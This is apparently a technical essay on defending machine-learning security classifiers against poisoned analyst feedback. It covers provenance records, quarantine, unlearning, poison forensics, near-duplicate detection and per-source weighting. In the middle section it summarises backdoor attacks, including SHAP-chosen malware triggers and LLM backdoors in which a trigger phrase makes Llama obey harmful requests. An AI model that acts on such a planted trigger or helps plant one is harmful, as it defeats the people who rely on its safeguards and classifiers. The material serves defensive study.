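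Overall accuracy is a poor measure of such an attack. The campaign accounts for 75 of 9,600 events, so a classifier that missed all of them would lose less than one percentage point of accuracy. Theoretical worst-case bounds on poisoning have a similar limitation when they limit the total error an attacker can cause with a given fraction of the training set, because a small total can still include every event the attacker wants missed.

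### Backdoors in malware classifiers

A false verdict has to outweigh the true verdicts on the same campaign. An attacker who plants a backdoor can avoid this by choosing a trigger that hardly any honest example contains.

Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) showed in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* that an attacker can plant a backdoor in a classifier without any false labels. Security companies often train on files from shared feeds that accept programs from anyone and label them with a pool of antivirus engines. The attacker adds a trigger to harmless programs and submits them. The engines correctly label them benign, and a classifier trained on them learns to associate the trigger with safe software. The attacker then adds the same trigger to his malware so that the classifier will mistake it for safe software.

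The trigger is a combination of feature values. The researchers chose it using SHAP, which estimates how far each feature pushes a model's score towards "malicious" or "benign". In the most effective version, they picked the features with the most overall influence, then chose common values of those features that gave only weak evidence either way.

The researchers tested the attack on EMBER, a public collection of Windows programs with 600,000 labelled training files, half of them malicious, and 2,351 features for each file. The main target was LightGBM, a model that adds up the scores of many small decision trees. With 6,000 poisoned files, or 1% of the training set, and a trigger of eight features, the classifier caught on average less than 3% of the malware that carried the trigger. An unpoisoned model had caught all of those files before the trigger was added. With 1,500 poisoned files,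 the poisoned classifier caught less than half. Accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1% on average. A neural network was more resistant, but with a trigger of 32 features and 1% of the training set poisoned, it caught only about 5% of the malware that carried the trigger.

Those figures assume an attacker who can set any feature, which real programs do not allow. Most of EMBER's features are compressed summaries that are hard to set to a chosen value, and changing others might stop the program from running. Severi and colleagues wrote a tool that could change 17 features of arbitrary Windows programs. An attacker who was limited to those 17 and could query the model but not inspect it still cut detection of triggered malware to about 45% with 1% poison. In the scenario with the weakest attacker, he also had only a fifth of the training data and had to practise on a different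 type of model. Detection then fell by about 11% with 1% poison and by about 40% with 4%.

Their explanation of why the attack works is consistent with the leaf arithmetic. The poisoned files form a dense cluster around the trigger, and the model adjusts to them if there are few unpoisoned files nearby or if its evidence in that region was already weak. With their more aggressive triggers, three or four features were enough to separate the poisoned files from every unpoisoned one.

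That isolation also makes the files easier to find. The researchers ran an anomaly detector over the 32 most important features, and it removed all 6,000 poisoned files from the LightGBM training set, along with about 11,500 harmless ones. They then built a stealthier trigger from values that occur together in hundreds or thousands of real benign programs. The same detector found only 204 of the 6,000 files poisoned with this trigger. But the stealthier attack was also weaker against LightGBM, which, with the 17 editable features, still caught 83% of the malware carrying the trigger, compared with 56% for the best aggressive trigger.

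The attack would take more work against analyst feedback than against a public feed, because the attacker's files would have to look suspicious enough to raise an alert and still turn out benign. But the attacker might need far fewer files, since 1% of the training set in the twelve-analyst company is 96 files.

### Number or fraction?

Severi and colleagues varied the share of poisoned files in a training set of fixed size, so their results don't show whether an attacker would need ten times as many poisoned files if the set were ten times as large.

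*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) addresses this question for large language models. The researchers, from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The largest were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by random gibberish. A successful backdoor would make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

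The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training text. It failed with 100 documents and succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Training the two smaller models on half or double the usual amount of clean text made little difference.

The same held for fine-tuning, in which engineers train an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, as they might when adapting one to sort alerts. Souly and colleagues taught GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, to answer in German whenever a trigger appeared. It took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to make this work more than 80% of the time, whether the whole set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. In another experiment they taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to obey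 harmful requests that contained a trigger. They fitted a curve to the results, with β for the number of poisoned examples and *n* for the size of the set:

success rate = 0.86 · *n*^(−0.86^β)

For a success rate of 80%, this formula gives about 30 poisoned examples when *n* is 1,000 and about 34 when *n* is 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit nearly as well, so the curve summarizes their data rather than establishing a general law.

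The constant number of poisoned examples is consistent with the claim that the share within an event family matters, because the clean data in these experiments did not contain the trigger. However much clean data the researchers added, the poison made up all of the examples with the trigger. In the Llama experiment they also included harmful requests without the trigger, which the model was to refuse, and always used as many of these as poisoned examples. The data that grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples consisted of ordinary questions on other subjects. So the results probably show that unrelated clean data does little to dilute a backdoor, and the leaf formula implies the same for false verdicts.

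Kaspersky's attack on its own spam filter supports the same conclusion. It needed far less poisoned data when that data used the new model's release date as a trigger than when it only imitated the rival's headers. The rival's real mail in the training data presumably contradicted the plain imitations, but none of it could have carried a date still in the future.

For label flipping, the number of false verdicts an attacker needs grows with the number of true verdicts on the campaign, rather than staying constant. If the company hired more analysts and 30 true verdicts came in instead of 15, the attacker would need twice as many false ones. More feedback on the campaign under attack helps the defender, but more feedback on anything else mainly makes the false verdicts harder to notice.

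The 2025 study is weak evidence of exactly how many poisoned events it takes to change a security classifier. Its models generate text and have hundreds of millions of parameters or more, while a phishing filter may be a few hundred trees fitted to a table of features. Large models also tend to learn from fewer examples. The study tested simple backdoors triggered by a fixed phrase, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviour. A SOC can reasonably conclude that a bigger training set is no defence in itself, but not that 249 poisoned events are safe or that 250 will succeed.

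Some designs turn each report into several training examples. *Rapid Response* systems, for example, retrain a language model's safety filter on synthetic variations of reported attacks. *Rapid Poison* (2026) calculates that 18 poisoned reports could become 54 to 72 training examples.

Souly and colleagues also found that backdoors can fade. When they put all the poisoned examples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning and followed them with 100,000 clean ones, the backdoor almost disappeared. Direct contradiction worked much faster on GPT-3.5-turbo, where about 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut the backdoor's success rate below 30%. A security team that keeps training the same model on new verdicts might therefore undo some poisoning without noticing. But if the team refits its classifier from scratch on everything in the store, as is common with decision trees, it would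 train on the same poisoned events every time until somebody removed them.

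## What must be recorded so that feedback can be held back and later withdrawn?

Before a team can remove poisoned verdicts, it has to find them and work out which models trained on them. A store that keeps only each event and its current label is little help with either task, because it doesn't record who gave the label, what earlier labels the event had, or which models trained on them.

### The record for one verdict

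In the first invented example, an email in a supplier's name asked an employee to confirm new bank details. A usable record of the analyst's verdict might look like this:

| Field | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Event identifier | mail-48213 | Finding the message in the mail system's logs |
| Content hash | 9f2c…e1 | Detecting changes to the stored message |
| Features at the time | Domain age 3 days; link text and target differ | Training |
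| Source and login session | Analyst 4, session 7731 | Finding everything a stolen account did |
| Verdict | Malicious | Training |
| Reason | Link leads to a copied login page | Review |
| Model version and score on the analyst's screen | Version 1, 0.83 | Tracing a bad model's influence on later verdicts |
| Times | Event 3 March, 09:02; verdict 09:40; correction: none | Reconstructing what the company knew on any date |

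A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Changing a single character of the file changes the fingerprint completely, and with a modern hash function nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. Because the record holds only the message's hash, the company can keep the message elsewhere and delete it after a privacy request without damaging the history. The features may still be personal data, though.

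The company should store the features that the classifier computed when the email arrived, because some of them change. The sender's domain was 3 days old on 3 March. If a training job looks up the age again four weeks later, it gets 31 days, and the classifier learns that phishing domains are about a month old. Even with 2,351 features per event, as in the EMBER malware collection, the features for 9,600 verdicts take up only about 180 megabytes at eight bytes each.

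Each verdict should be recorded with a session identifier as well as an account name, because someone who steals an analyst's account submits verdicts under the same name. The team can sometimes use the session identifier to tell the two people apart, if the company also logs the device and network address behind each session. The record should also include the model's score, because an analyst who sees a low score such as 0.05 next to an email may look at it less carefully. If that model later turns out to be poisoned, the team can list the verdicts that analysts gave after seeing its scores.

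### Corrections

Analysts change their minds, and they should. But a correction has to be a new entry that points to the old one. Suppose the store holds this history for another email, an invoice in a known supplier's name:

| Entry | Time | Source | Verdict | Reason | Replaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 March, 10:20 | Analyst 4 | Benign | Known supplier | – |
| 2 | 5 March, 14:15 | Analyst 4 | Malicious | Supplier says it never sent this | 1 |
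| 3 | 20 March, 22:50 | Analyst 9 | Benign | Supplier confirmed by phone | 2 |

The first correction is honest, but the second comes from a thief using analyst 9's account. If each correction overwrote the last verdict, the store would contain a benign label with a plausible reason and no record that the supplier had told analyst 4 the opposite. With the full history, a reviewer can see the contradiction and ring the supplier. An engineer can also tell that a retraining set frozen on 14 March contained entry 2, regardless of later entries.

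A correction has to go through quarantine like any other verdict, or an attacker could get a true verdict released and then reverse it. In the meantime, the old verdict should probably stay in force, even though the classifier will sometimes train on an honest mistake for one more round. Leaving the event out of training until someone settles the dispute would let an attacker remove the 15 true verdicts on his campaign simply by disputing them.

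### States and transitions

A verdict is always in one of five states, and each change of state adds a new entry with a name and a time.

| Transition | Who may cause it |
|---|---|
| New verdict → received | The source, through the alert system |
| Received → quarantined | A program, after checking that the record is complete and its signature valid |
| Received → rejected | The same program, if either check fails |
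| Quarantined → released | A reviewer who did not give the verdict |
| Quarantined → rejected | A reviewer, with a written reason |
| Released → withdrawn | A reviewer or incident responder, with a written reason |

The account that runs the training job can read only released verdicts. Unlike a rejected verdict, a withdrawn one may already have been used to train a model, so every withdrawal should start a search for the models that trained on it. Both states are permanent. If a colleague re-examines the event and reaches the same conclusion as the original analyst, she gives a new verdict under her own name.

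Withdrawal needs some protection too. An attacker who could withdraw verdicts freely wouldn't need to give false ones, because he could remove the true verdicts on his campaign after their release. A company might let one responder suspend a whole account immediately but require a second signature before excluding that account's verdicts from the next retraining.

### Fixing the contents of a retraining set

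When engineers assemble a retraining set, they write a manifest, which is a list of what the set contains. Each line gives a verdict entry's number and label, and the hashes of the event and its features. The heading gives the cut-off date, the number of lines and the version of the training code. A program hashes the whole list, and the reviewer signs that hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Before training starts, the job recomputes every hash and stops if even one of the 9,600 labels has changed.

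Manifests also provide lineage, the record of which model came from which data. If every model file includes the hash of its manifest, one search finds all the models trained on a given verdict.

Official guidance asks for much of this. The main document is NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They want organisations to handle user feedback with the same security standards as training data. They also ask for:

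- a cryptographically signed, append-only ledger of changes to the data, so that no single party can alter it undetected
- a signature on each revision from the person who made it
- hash checks on data in storage and in transit
- a check of the database's certificate at every training run, with an order to abort training and audit the whole database if it fails.

CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages federal agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guide, but does not require them to do anything.

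Parts of the advice fit analyst feedback badly. The NSA and its partners recommend that organisations not store suspicious data. That is sensible for a dataset from an outside supplier, but a SOC that threw away suspicious verdicts would destroy its evidence of a stolen account. The agencies also suggest that slow changes in a model's performance are more likely to be natural drift, and abrupt changes an attack. But an attacker who adds a little more poison each week, as in Huang and colleagues' experiments on network traffic, would look like drift. The agencies' closest advice to quarantine concerns Wikipedia, where malicious edits made shortly before a scheduled snapshot can end up in training data. They recommend freezing edits long enough to review them before the snapshot is released.

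### What hashes and signatures prove

A valid signature and matching hashes prove that nobody has altered a verdict since it was signed. The company can also detect deletions if each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, because removing the 15 true verdicts would then break the chain. An intruder with full control of the store could rebuild the chain from that point on, so the company should regularly copy the latest hash to a system with separate logins.

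None of this shows whether a verdict was true. The thief's 60 false verdicts have valid signatures and matching hashes, and they would pass every check in the manifest. A signature proves only that someone used an analyst's key, not that the analyst gave the verdict. If logging in is enough to unlock the key, intruders who can log in as any user, like those in Microsoft's ransomware case, can also sign verdicts as any user. The NSA and its partners similarly note that content credentials, signed metadata that record where a file came from, are not enough on their own for a reader to tell whether the content is "true".

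### Recovering from the stolen account

Suppose the checks missed the 60 false verdicts at the twelve-analyst company. Version 1 of the classifier came from a vendor, and each retraining adds four weeks of new verdicts to the old ones. The alert threshold is 0.5.

| Weeks | Model in use | New verdicts | Verdicts on the thief's campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Version 1 | 9,600 | 60 false, 15 true |
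| 5–8 | Version 2, trained on 9,600 verdicts | 9,600 | None |
| 9–10 | Version 3, trained on 19,200 verdicts | 4,800, all still in quarantine | None |

Version 2 gives the campaign a score of about 0.2, so its messages stop raising alerts. The thief doesn't need to lie again, and the verdicts from weeks 5 to 8 contain nothing suspicious. At the end of week 10 the company discovers that the account was stolen.

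The first step is to list the account's 2,000 verdicts, of which 1,600 have gone into training and 400 are still in quarantine. Only 60 are false, and the session identifiers may identify them, for instance if they all came from an unfamiliar device. Withdrawing only those would be risky, since the thief may also have used the analyst's own computer. Re-examining the other 1,940 would take one analyst almost ten weeks. It would take less work to withdraw or reject all 2,000 and re-examine only the events in families nobody else has judged. The second retraining set would then lose about 8% of its verdicts, nearly all of them correct.

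The manifests show that versions 2 and 3 both trained on the false verdicts, so they may also have affected later feedback. The other 11 analysts gave 13,200 verdicts while version 2 or 3 was running, and most of these are probably fine. The bigger problem is that messages from the campaign arrived for six weeks without raising an alert, so they have no verdicts to correct. To find them, the company can run version 1 on all the mail from weeks 5 to 10 and look for messages that it flags but the later versions passed. This works only if the company has kept the features of mail that raised no alert, which a store of verdicts would not contain. The search is urgent because those phishing emails are still in people's inboxes.

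The company can then roll back to version 1 or retrain. A rollback takes minutes if the old model and its feature code are still available, but the classifier loses everything it learned from eight weeks of honest feedback. Retraining keeps that knowledge but takes longer, mostly because people have to decide which verdicts to leave out. The obvious course is to roll back at once and retrain while the old model runs. A company without a vendor's model has to return to the last version trained without any feedback the account gave after the earliest plausible date of the theft. Investigators often can't determine exactly when the theft happened, and choosing too late a date would leave a poisoned model in place.

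Retraining can fail to undo the harm if the list of withdrawn verdicts misses some of the false ones. *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, a study of models whose owners know only part of the manipulated data, manipulated 1% of a training set and found that retraining without 80% of the manipulated examples did not remove the harm. In the twelve-analyst company, finding 80% of the false verdicts would leave 12 of them alongside 15 true ones. If the campaign has its own leaf in the decision tree, its score would be 15/27, or about 0.56, which is enough for an alert at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9. Withdrawing every verdict from the attacker's account avoids the problem, provided the attacker had only one account.

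### Retraining only part of the model

Training a large model from scratch can take weeks and cost a great deal. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) presents SISA, a cheaper procedure for companies to use when people ask them to delete their data. The paper sets a strict standard that the procedure must produce each possible model with the same probability as training without the deleted data would.

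SISA stands for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. Engineers split the training data into *S* separate shards and train one model on each, with no exchange between them. Within a shard they add the data in *R* slices and save the model before each new slice. To classify an event, the models vote. To delete an example, the engineers go to the one shard that contains it, load the model they saved before its slice and train again from there. For a single deletion this is at best

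(*R* + 1) · *S* / 2

times as fast as retraining everything.

The gain shrinks quickly as deletions accumulate. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues calculated a speed-up of 4.63 times for 8 deletions from a set of shopping records and 2.45 times for 18 deletions from a set of house-number images. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs, the speed-up was only 1.36 times for 39 deletions. Accuracy there, counting a model's five best guesses, fell by over 19 points, though starting from a pretrained model cut that loss to about two points. Sharding helps only while the number of deletions is less than three times the number of shards.

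A stolen account far exceeds that limit. If the company scattered the account's 1,600 released verdicts at random over 20 shards, every shard would contain some of them and every model would need retraining. The company could instead give each analyst a shard, so that a stolen account affects one model in twelve. Bourtoule and colleagues test a similar idea, which groups data by how likely its owners are to request deletion. But with one shard per analyst, each model learns from only one person's verdicts, so if five analysts have seen a campaign, only five models are trained on it.

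Slicing by date suits this kind of incident better, because the thief's verdicts all come after a certain day. A company that trains the same neural network further each month and saves each version already has such slices. It can go back to the version from before the theft and retrain it on the clean verdicts that came later. Decision trees gain nothing from slicing, since new data can change the first split and engineers then have to rebuild the whole tree. That probably takes minutes on 17,600 verdicts.

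### From a missed attack to the verdicts behind it

So far the company has known which account to distrust, but often it will have only a phishing email that the classifier missed. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that starts from one such mistake and looks for the training examples that caused it.

The tool first estimates how each training example pulls on the weights in the network's last layer, and sorts the examples into two clusters by the direction of that pull. It then makes the network roughly forget one cluster, by training it to give no preference for any answer on those examples, and tests the original mistake again. Let *x* be the misclassified event, *y* the wrong answer, *F* the original network and *F*⁻ the network after forgetting. The loss ℓ is small when a network is confident in *y*. The cluster counts as innocent if

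ℓ(*F*⁻(*x*), *y*) ≤ ℓ(*F*(*x*), *y*).

If the network is at least as confident in the wrong answer without a cluster of examples, that cluster can't have been the cause. The tool sets the innocent cluster aside, splits the remaining examples in two and repeats the test until it can remove nothing more. The difference in loss is usually clear. In one test on images, the loss started at 0.09, fell to 0.02 without an innocent cluster and rose to 6.91 without a poisoned one.

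Shan and colleagues also tried the tool on Severi and colleagues' malware backdoor, planted in a neural network trained on EMBER's 600,000 files. Of the files the tool flagged, 99.2% were poisoned, and it found 98.2% of all the poisoned files. This took about 58 minutes on one machine. Of two older defences adapted to the same job, one found about 15% of the poisoned files and the other found none. An attacker who knows about the tool can try to blur the clusters with extra harmless examples. In a test on face recognition, adding 10,000 of these lowered the tool's precision from 99.8% to 94.1%, but the attack's success rate fell from 99.8% to 21%.

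The tool can also help distinguish poisoning from other causes of a missed email. If forgetting either cluster affects the mistake, the cause is probably an ordinary weakness of the model. The researchers tested the tool on about 2,500 mistakes of this kind, and it flagged none of them as poisoning.

In the twelve-analyst company, such a tool might trace one missed email to the 60 false verdicts, and the records would link those verdicts to one account. But it relies on gradients, so it would not work on decision trees without changes. It also investigates one attack at a time, and an attacker could stage a mistake that implicates an innocent person. Shan and colleagues therefore want a person to confirm the result before anyone acts on it, and they depend on tamper-proof records of origin. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated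 Learning*, have since extended the approach to models that many participants train together without pooling their data. Their method looks for malicious participants, which is closer to what a SOC wants to know.

### Can a model forget without retraining?

Approximate unlearning methods adjust a finished model so that it behaves roughly as if it had never seen certain examples. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight of them under generous conditions, with a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the original training's computing time. The tests used an image classifier and GPT-2, a small language model that classified film reviews. No method matched retraining across the attacks.

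The results depended heavily on the attacker's goal. When the goal was to lower accuracy in general, 1,250 poisoned images reduced the image classifier's accuracy to 69.6%. Further training on the clean data raised it to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% that retraining achieved. But the same method typically failed against poison aimed at particular images, even though overall accuracy looked good. A thief who wants to get one campaign past a security classifier is using this targeted kind of poison. The methods also did well on a standard privacy test for whether a model retains information about an example, so a team that relied on that test would wrongly conclude that the poison was gone.

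Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they checked on simpler models. Poisoned examples move a model much further than the same number of ordinary ones, so undoing their effect takes more steps than the budget allows. Poisoned examples also move the model in directions that clean data hardly affects, so more clean training doesn't push it back. This suggests that it would be risky to rely on backdoors fading the way Souly and colleagues observed.

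Later work has not overturned the finding. *MUBox* (2025), a set of tests for unlearning methods, includes label flipping, with 2,500 or 5,000 false labels in a set of small images. One method handled 2,500 false labels but could not maintain the model's accuracy with 5,000. *MUBox* concludes that success varies significantly with the type and setting of the attack, and it too assumes that the owners have already identified the poisoned data.

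The best case for approximate unlearning is when investigators have found only part of the poison. In the experiments of *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, a method called SSD, which weakens the parts of a network that matter most to the suspect examples, removed a simple image backdoor when given only 10% of the poison. Retraining without that 10% would have planted the backdoor again, because the other 90% would still have been in the data. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) developed a version of SSD that reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. But SSD was one of the eight methods that Pawelczyk's group tested, and it failed against their stronger attacks even with the full list of poisoned examples. It may still be worth trying on a large neural network when investigators suspect that their list is incomplete.

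Attackers can also poison data so that some approximate unlearning methods take longer to remove it, as *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes. When a phishing classifier trains in minutes, the company has little reason to take on these risks and can simply retrain it without the withdrawn verdicts.

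## How can duplicated and concentrated feedback be detected?

The company could have avoided most of that recovery work by noticing the 60 false verdicts while they were still in quarantine. Their signatures were valid, but one account had given the same verdict 60 times on near-copies of one email. A program can search for such unusual patterns without determining whether any verdict is true.

Repetition alone is weak evidence that feedback has been manipulated. Near-identical events are normal, because a phishing campaign may send hundreds of variants of one message. Repeated verdicts can be innocent too. An analyst who recognises a campaign may select 60 messages and mark them all malicious with one click, which gives the training job 60 labels from one judgement. A useful check therefore counts events and judgements separately.

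| What repeats | Likely causes | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Same event, same source | A program sent the verdict twice | One verdict |
| Same event, several sources | Second opinions | One verdict per source |
| Similar events, one source | A bulk click, a specialist or a stolen account | Limited weight |
| Similar events, several sources | A large campaign, or one person behind several accounts | Full weight, unless the accounts act together |

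### Grouping events into families

A hash matches only identical messages, but campaigns usually vary their wording or details. A program therefore normalises each message before hashing it, by converting the text to lower case, removing extra spaces and replacing names, numbers and the unique parts of links with placeholders. Messages that differ only in those details then have the same hash.

Normalisation would have saved PhishTank's volunteers a great deal of work. Anyone can submit a suspected phishing link to this website, and registered users vote on whether it is one. Moore and Clayton's *Evaluating the Wisdom of Crowds in Assessing Phishing Websites* examined 200,908 links submitted between February and September 2007. A gang known as rock-phish put a different identifier into every link it sent, so PhishTank treated each one as new. The gang's links made up 60% of all submissions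 but led to only 3,260 domains. Users cast 550,851 votes on these links, and at least once they voted a link harmless after correctly identifying five others on the same domain, a contradiction that grouping the links by domain would have exposed.

Grouping can also be too broad. On a hosting service that thousands of customers share, one domain may hold both phishing pages and harmless ones.

Rewritten messages need a measure of similarity. The program cuts each message into shingles, which are overlapping runs of, say, three words. If *A* and *B* are the sets of shingles in two messages, their Jaccard similarity is

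J(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|,

the number of shingles they share divided by the number of different shingles in both together. Take the sentence "Please confirm the new bank details for invoice 4417 today" and a copy with the number 5290. Each has eight shingles and they share six, so there are ten different ones and J is 0.6. In a message of 100 words, changing one word in the middle leaves J at 0.94.

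MinHash estimates J from a short list of numbers for each message. A hash function turns each shingle into a number, and the program keeps the smallest number for each message. Every shingle in the two messages has the same chance of producing the smallest number overall. The two messages' smallest numbers match only if that shingle is in both, which has probability J. The program repeats this with *k* hash functions and uses the share of matches as its estimate. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), a paper on a collection of Somali web pages, gives the standard error as √(J(1 − J)/*k*), which is 0.04 for J = 0.8 and *k* = 100.

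Banding then avoids most of the comparisons. The program splits the 100 numbers into *b* = 20 bands of *r* = 5 and compares two messages further only if all five numbers agree in at least one band. All the numbers in a given band agree with probability J^*r*. The chance that no band agrees is therefore (1 − J^*r*)^*b*, and the chance that the program finds the pair is

1 − (1 − J^*r*)^*b*.

| Similarity of two messages | Chance of finding the pair |
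|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.7% |
| 0.5 | 47% |
| 0.6 | 80% |
| 0.8 | 99.96% |

*SomaliWeb v1* computes the exact similarity of every pair found this way and keeps those at 0.8 or above, so a false candidate adds only a little computing time. However, Leskovec (2025) points out in his Stanford course on large datasets that missed pairs never get this check. Still, in a family of 75 messages, two that fail to match directly will usually both match a third.

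The twelve-analyst company hardly needs banding, because its 9,600 events form about 46 million pairs and one computer can compare them all. A webmail provider needs banding, and the method works at that scale. *PUFFER* (Yang, Aldape and Millidge, 2026) describes an index of one billion documents that took about 1.75 hours to build, excluding the time to compute the hashes, and used 128 bytes of disk space per document.

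Programs often build families by joining matching pairs. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), on cleaning training text for language models, puts two documents in one cluster whenever a chain of similar pairs connects them. Yang and colleagues avoid such chains because common boilerplate would link huge numbers of documents. A long legal footer could do the same in company email. An attacker could also build a chain by sending messages that partly resemble both his phishing campaign and a large group of ordinary mail. If this added 300 events to his family of 75, his false verdicts would fall from 80% of the family to 16%. The program should strip footers and require every message to resemble a typical member of the family, not just its nearest neighbour.

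Sometimes a program should compare something other than text. In Kaspersky's attack on its own spam filter, for example, the poisoned messages shared their headers. Jaccard similarity works on any sets, so a program can also compare the features that the classifier uses. If the classifier can't tell two events apart, a verdict on one affects how it classifies the other, however different the messages look to a person.

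A program that finds duplicates shouldn't simply delete them. People who prepare text for language models usually keep one document per cluster, but events in a family may have conflicting labels. A program that kept one of the 75 messages at random would keep a false label four times out of five. Also, if the store had discarded an honest verdict as a duplicate of a false one, later withdrawing the thief's verdicts would leave no verdict on that event. Yang and colleagues handle a similar problem by keeping index entries for documents that duplicate an earlier dataset, so the index stays correct if someone withdraws that dataset.

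### Measuring concentration

Suppose each source gave a share *p* of the verdicts in some group. The effective number of sources is

1 / Σ*p*²,

where the sum covers all the sources. Ten sources with equal shares give 10. If one of them gives nearly everything, the result is close to 1.

| Group of verdicts | Number of sources | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| All 9,600 | 12 | 12 |
| The attacked family | 6 | 1.5 |
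| "Malicious" verdicts in that family | 5 | 5 |
| "Benign" verdicts in that family | 1 | 1 |

Each analyst gave 800 verdicts, so the stolen account looks normal over the whole set. Within the family, its share is 0.8 and each of the five honest analysts has a share of 0.04, so the effective number of analysts is 1/(0.8² + 5 × 0.04²), or about 1.5. Only the calculation for the family reveals the attack, and splitting it by verdict shows which verdict depends on one person.

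A low effective number has to be compared with a baseline. If the company assigned alerts at random, 75 verdicts from 12 analysts would typically give an effective number of about 10.5, so 1.5 is remarkably low. Low numbers mean less in small families. With three verdicts, the effective number can't exceed 3, and about 23% of the time two of the three would come from the same analyst by chance, which gives 1.8. Shifts also lower the baseline, because only the analysts on duty see a campaign that arrives overnight.

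Assigning alerts to analysts at random also makes the attack harder, because a stolen account would receive about six of the campaign's 75 alerts. The thief can reach 60 only if analysts can choose their own alerts or change the verdicts on alerts assigned to others.

When anyone can take part, feedback is often far more concentrated than in this company. The 3,798 people and organisations that took part in PhishTank during Moore and Clayton's study period cast 881,511 votes, and 25 moderators cast 74% of them. Two anti-phishing organisations submitted 93,588 and 31,910 links. Their shares alone mean the effective number of submitters was at most 4.1.

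Moore and Clayton found that participation in PhishTank followed a power law. Among users with at least 60 submissions, the number with more than *x* fell roughly as *x*^−0.64, so a tenfold increase in *x* reduced the number of users by a factor of only about 4.4. One very active account can therefore outweigh hundreds of ordinary ones. Moore and Clayton thought attackers were probably too disorganised to bribe moderators, and described possible attacks on PhishTank's voting without reporting a real one.

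However, voters rejected just 1.2% of the links from the most active submitters, compared with 44% of those from people who submitted only one, so concentration did not mean poor quality.

### Caps and decaying weights

A cap limits how many verdicts from one source can count. Bursztein recommends limiting the number of training examples per user, or giving each further example from the same user less weight. The twelve-analyst company would need to apply the cap within each family, because a cap of 100 verdicts per account over the whole month would discard seven-eighths of the honest feedback and could still admit all 60 false verdicts.

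If each source is capped at five verdicts per family, only 5 of the thief's 60 verdicts count. All 15 verdicts from the honest analysts still count, because each analyst gave only three. If the campaign has its own leaf in a decision tree, its score rises from 0.2 to 15/20, or 0.75. The thief would need three accounts to match the true verdicts and four to outnumber them, 20 to 15. This assumes that the extra accounts belong to analysts who had not yet seen the campaign.

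Bursztein doesn't specify how the weights should decay. Two simple choices are to give a source's *n*th verdict on a family a weight of 1/*n*, and to halve the weight with each new verdict.

| Rule | Weight of 60 false verdicts from one account | Weight of the 15 true verdicts | Accounts needed to outweigh them |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 60 | 15 | 1 |
| Cap of 10 | 10 | 15 | 2 |
| Cap of 5 | 5 | 15 | 4 |
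| Cap of 3 | 3 | 15 | 6 |
| Cap of 1 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Weight 1/*n* | 4.7 | 9.2 | 2 |
| Weight halves each time | 2 | 8.75 | 5 |

Decaying weights are not automatically safer than a cap. Weights of 1/*n* reduce the honest analysts' second and third verdicts as well as the attacker's, and two stolen accounts are enough for the attacker to win. Halving the weight of each successive verdict is about as strong as a tight cap. One advantage of decay is that verdicts don't become worthless after a fixed number, so an attacker learns less by discovering the rule. A cap of three would have been the best choice here, but only because the honest analysts gave three verdicts each, which the company could not have known beforehand.

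None of these rules would help a SOC with a high alert threshold, such as 0.9, because even the best rule gives the campaign's messages a score of only 0.83 when a single account is stolen.

A cap removes little information from honest feedback when the discarded verdicts concern near-copies. A leaf with 5 malicious events and no benign ones has the same score as a leaf with 60 malicious events and no benign ones. However, many tree-building programs don't create leaves below a minimum size, and a capped family might be too small for its own leaf. The company can avoid this by keeping all 60 events and giving each a weight of 5/60.

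Moore and Clayton rejected capping each user's participation in PhishTank because some of its best users participate thousands of times and an attacker can register as many accounts as he likes. A cap hinders an attacker much more within a SOC, where he has to steal each additional account.

A cap per source doesn't limit correctly labelled poison. If an attacker sends hundreds of crafted messages and 12 honest analysts divide the labelling among themselves, no analyst stands out. Limiting the total weight of a family would reduce the effect, but it would also slow the classifier's response to a real campaign of the same size. It is therefore probably better to review a sudden large family than to reduce its weight automatically.

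### Accounts that act together

Once the attacker has several accounts, the behavior those accounts share is the useful evidence. Facebook faced this problem when spammers used fake and hijacked accounts to Like Pages and make them look popular.

*CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) defines lockstep behaviour as at least *n* users liking the same *m* or more Pages, with the group's likes for any one Page falling within a short time window. The windows for different Pages can be months apart, so waiting between Pages doesn't help the attacker. In practice the program also catches users who match the group on most of the Pages.

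Facebook keeps its settings secret, but Beutel and colleagues give an example with 20 users, 5 Pages and a window of one week. An attacker with 1,000 accounts could use all of them on four Pages. On every further Page, he could use only 19 a week without completing the pattern, which is a tighter restriction than any reasonable limit on individual users would impose.

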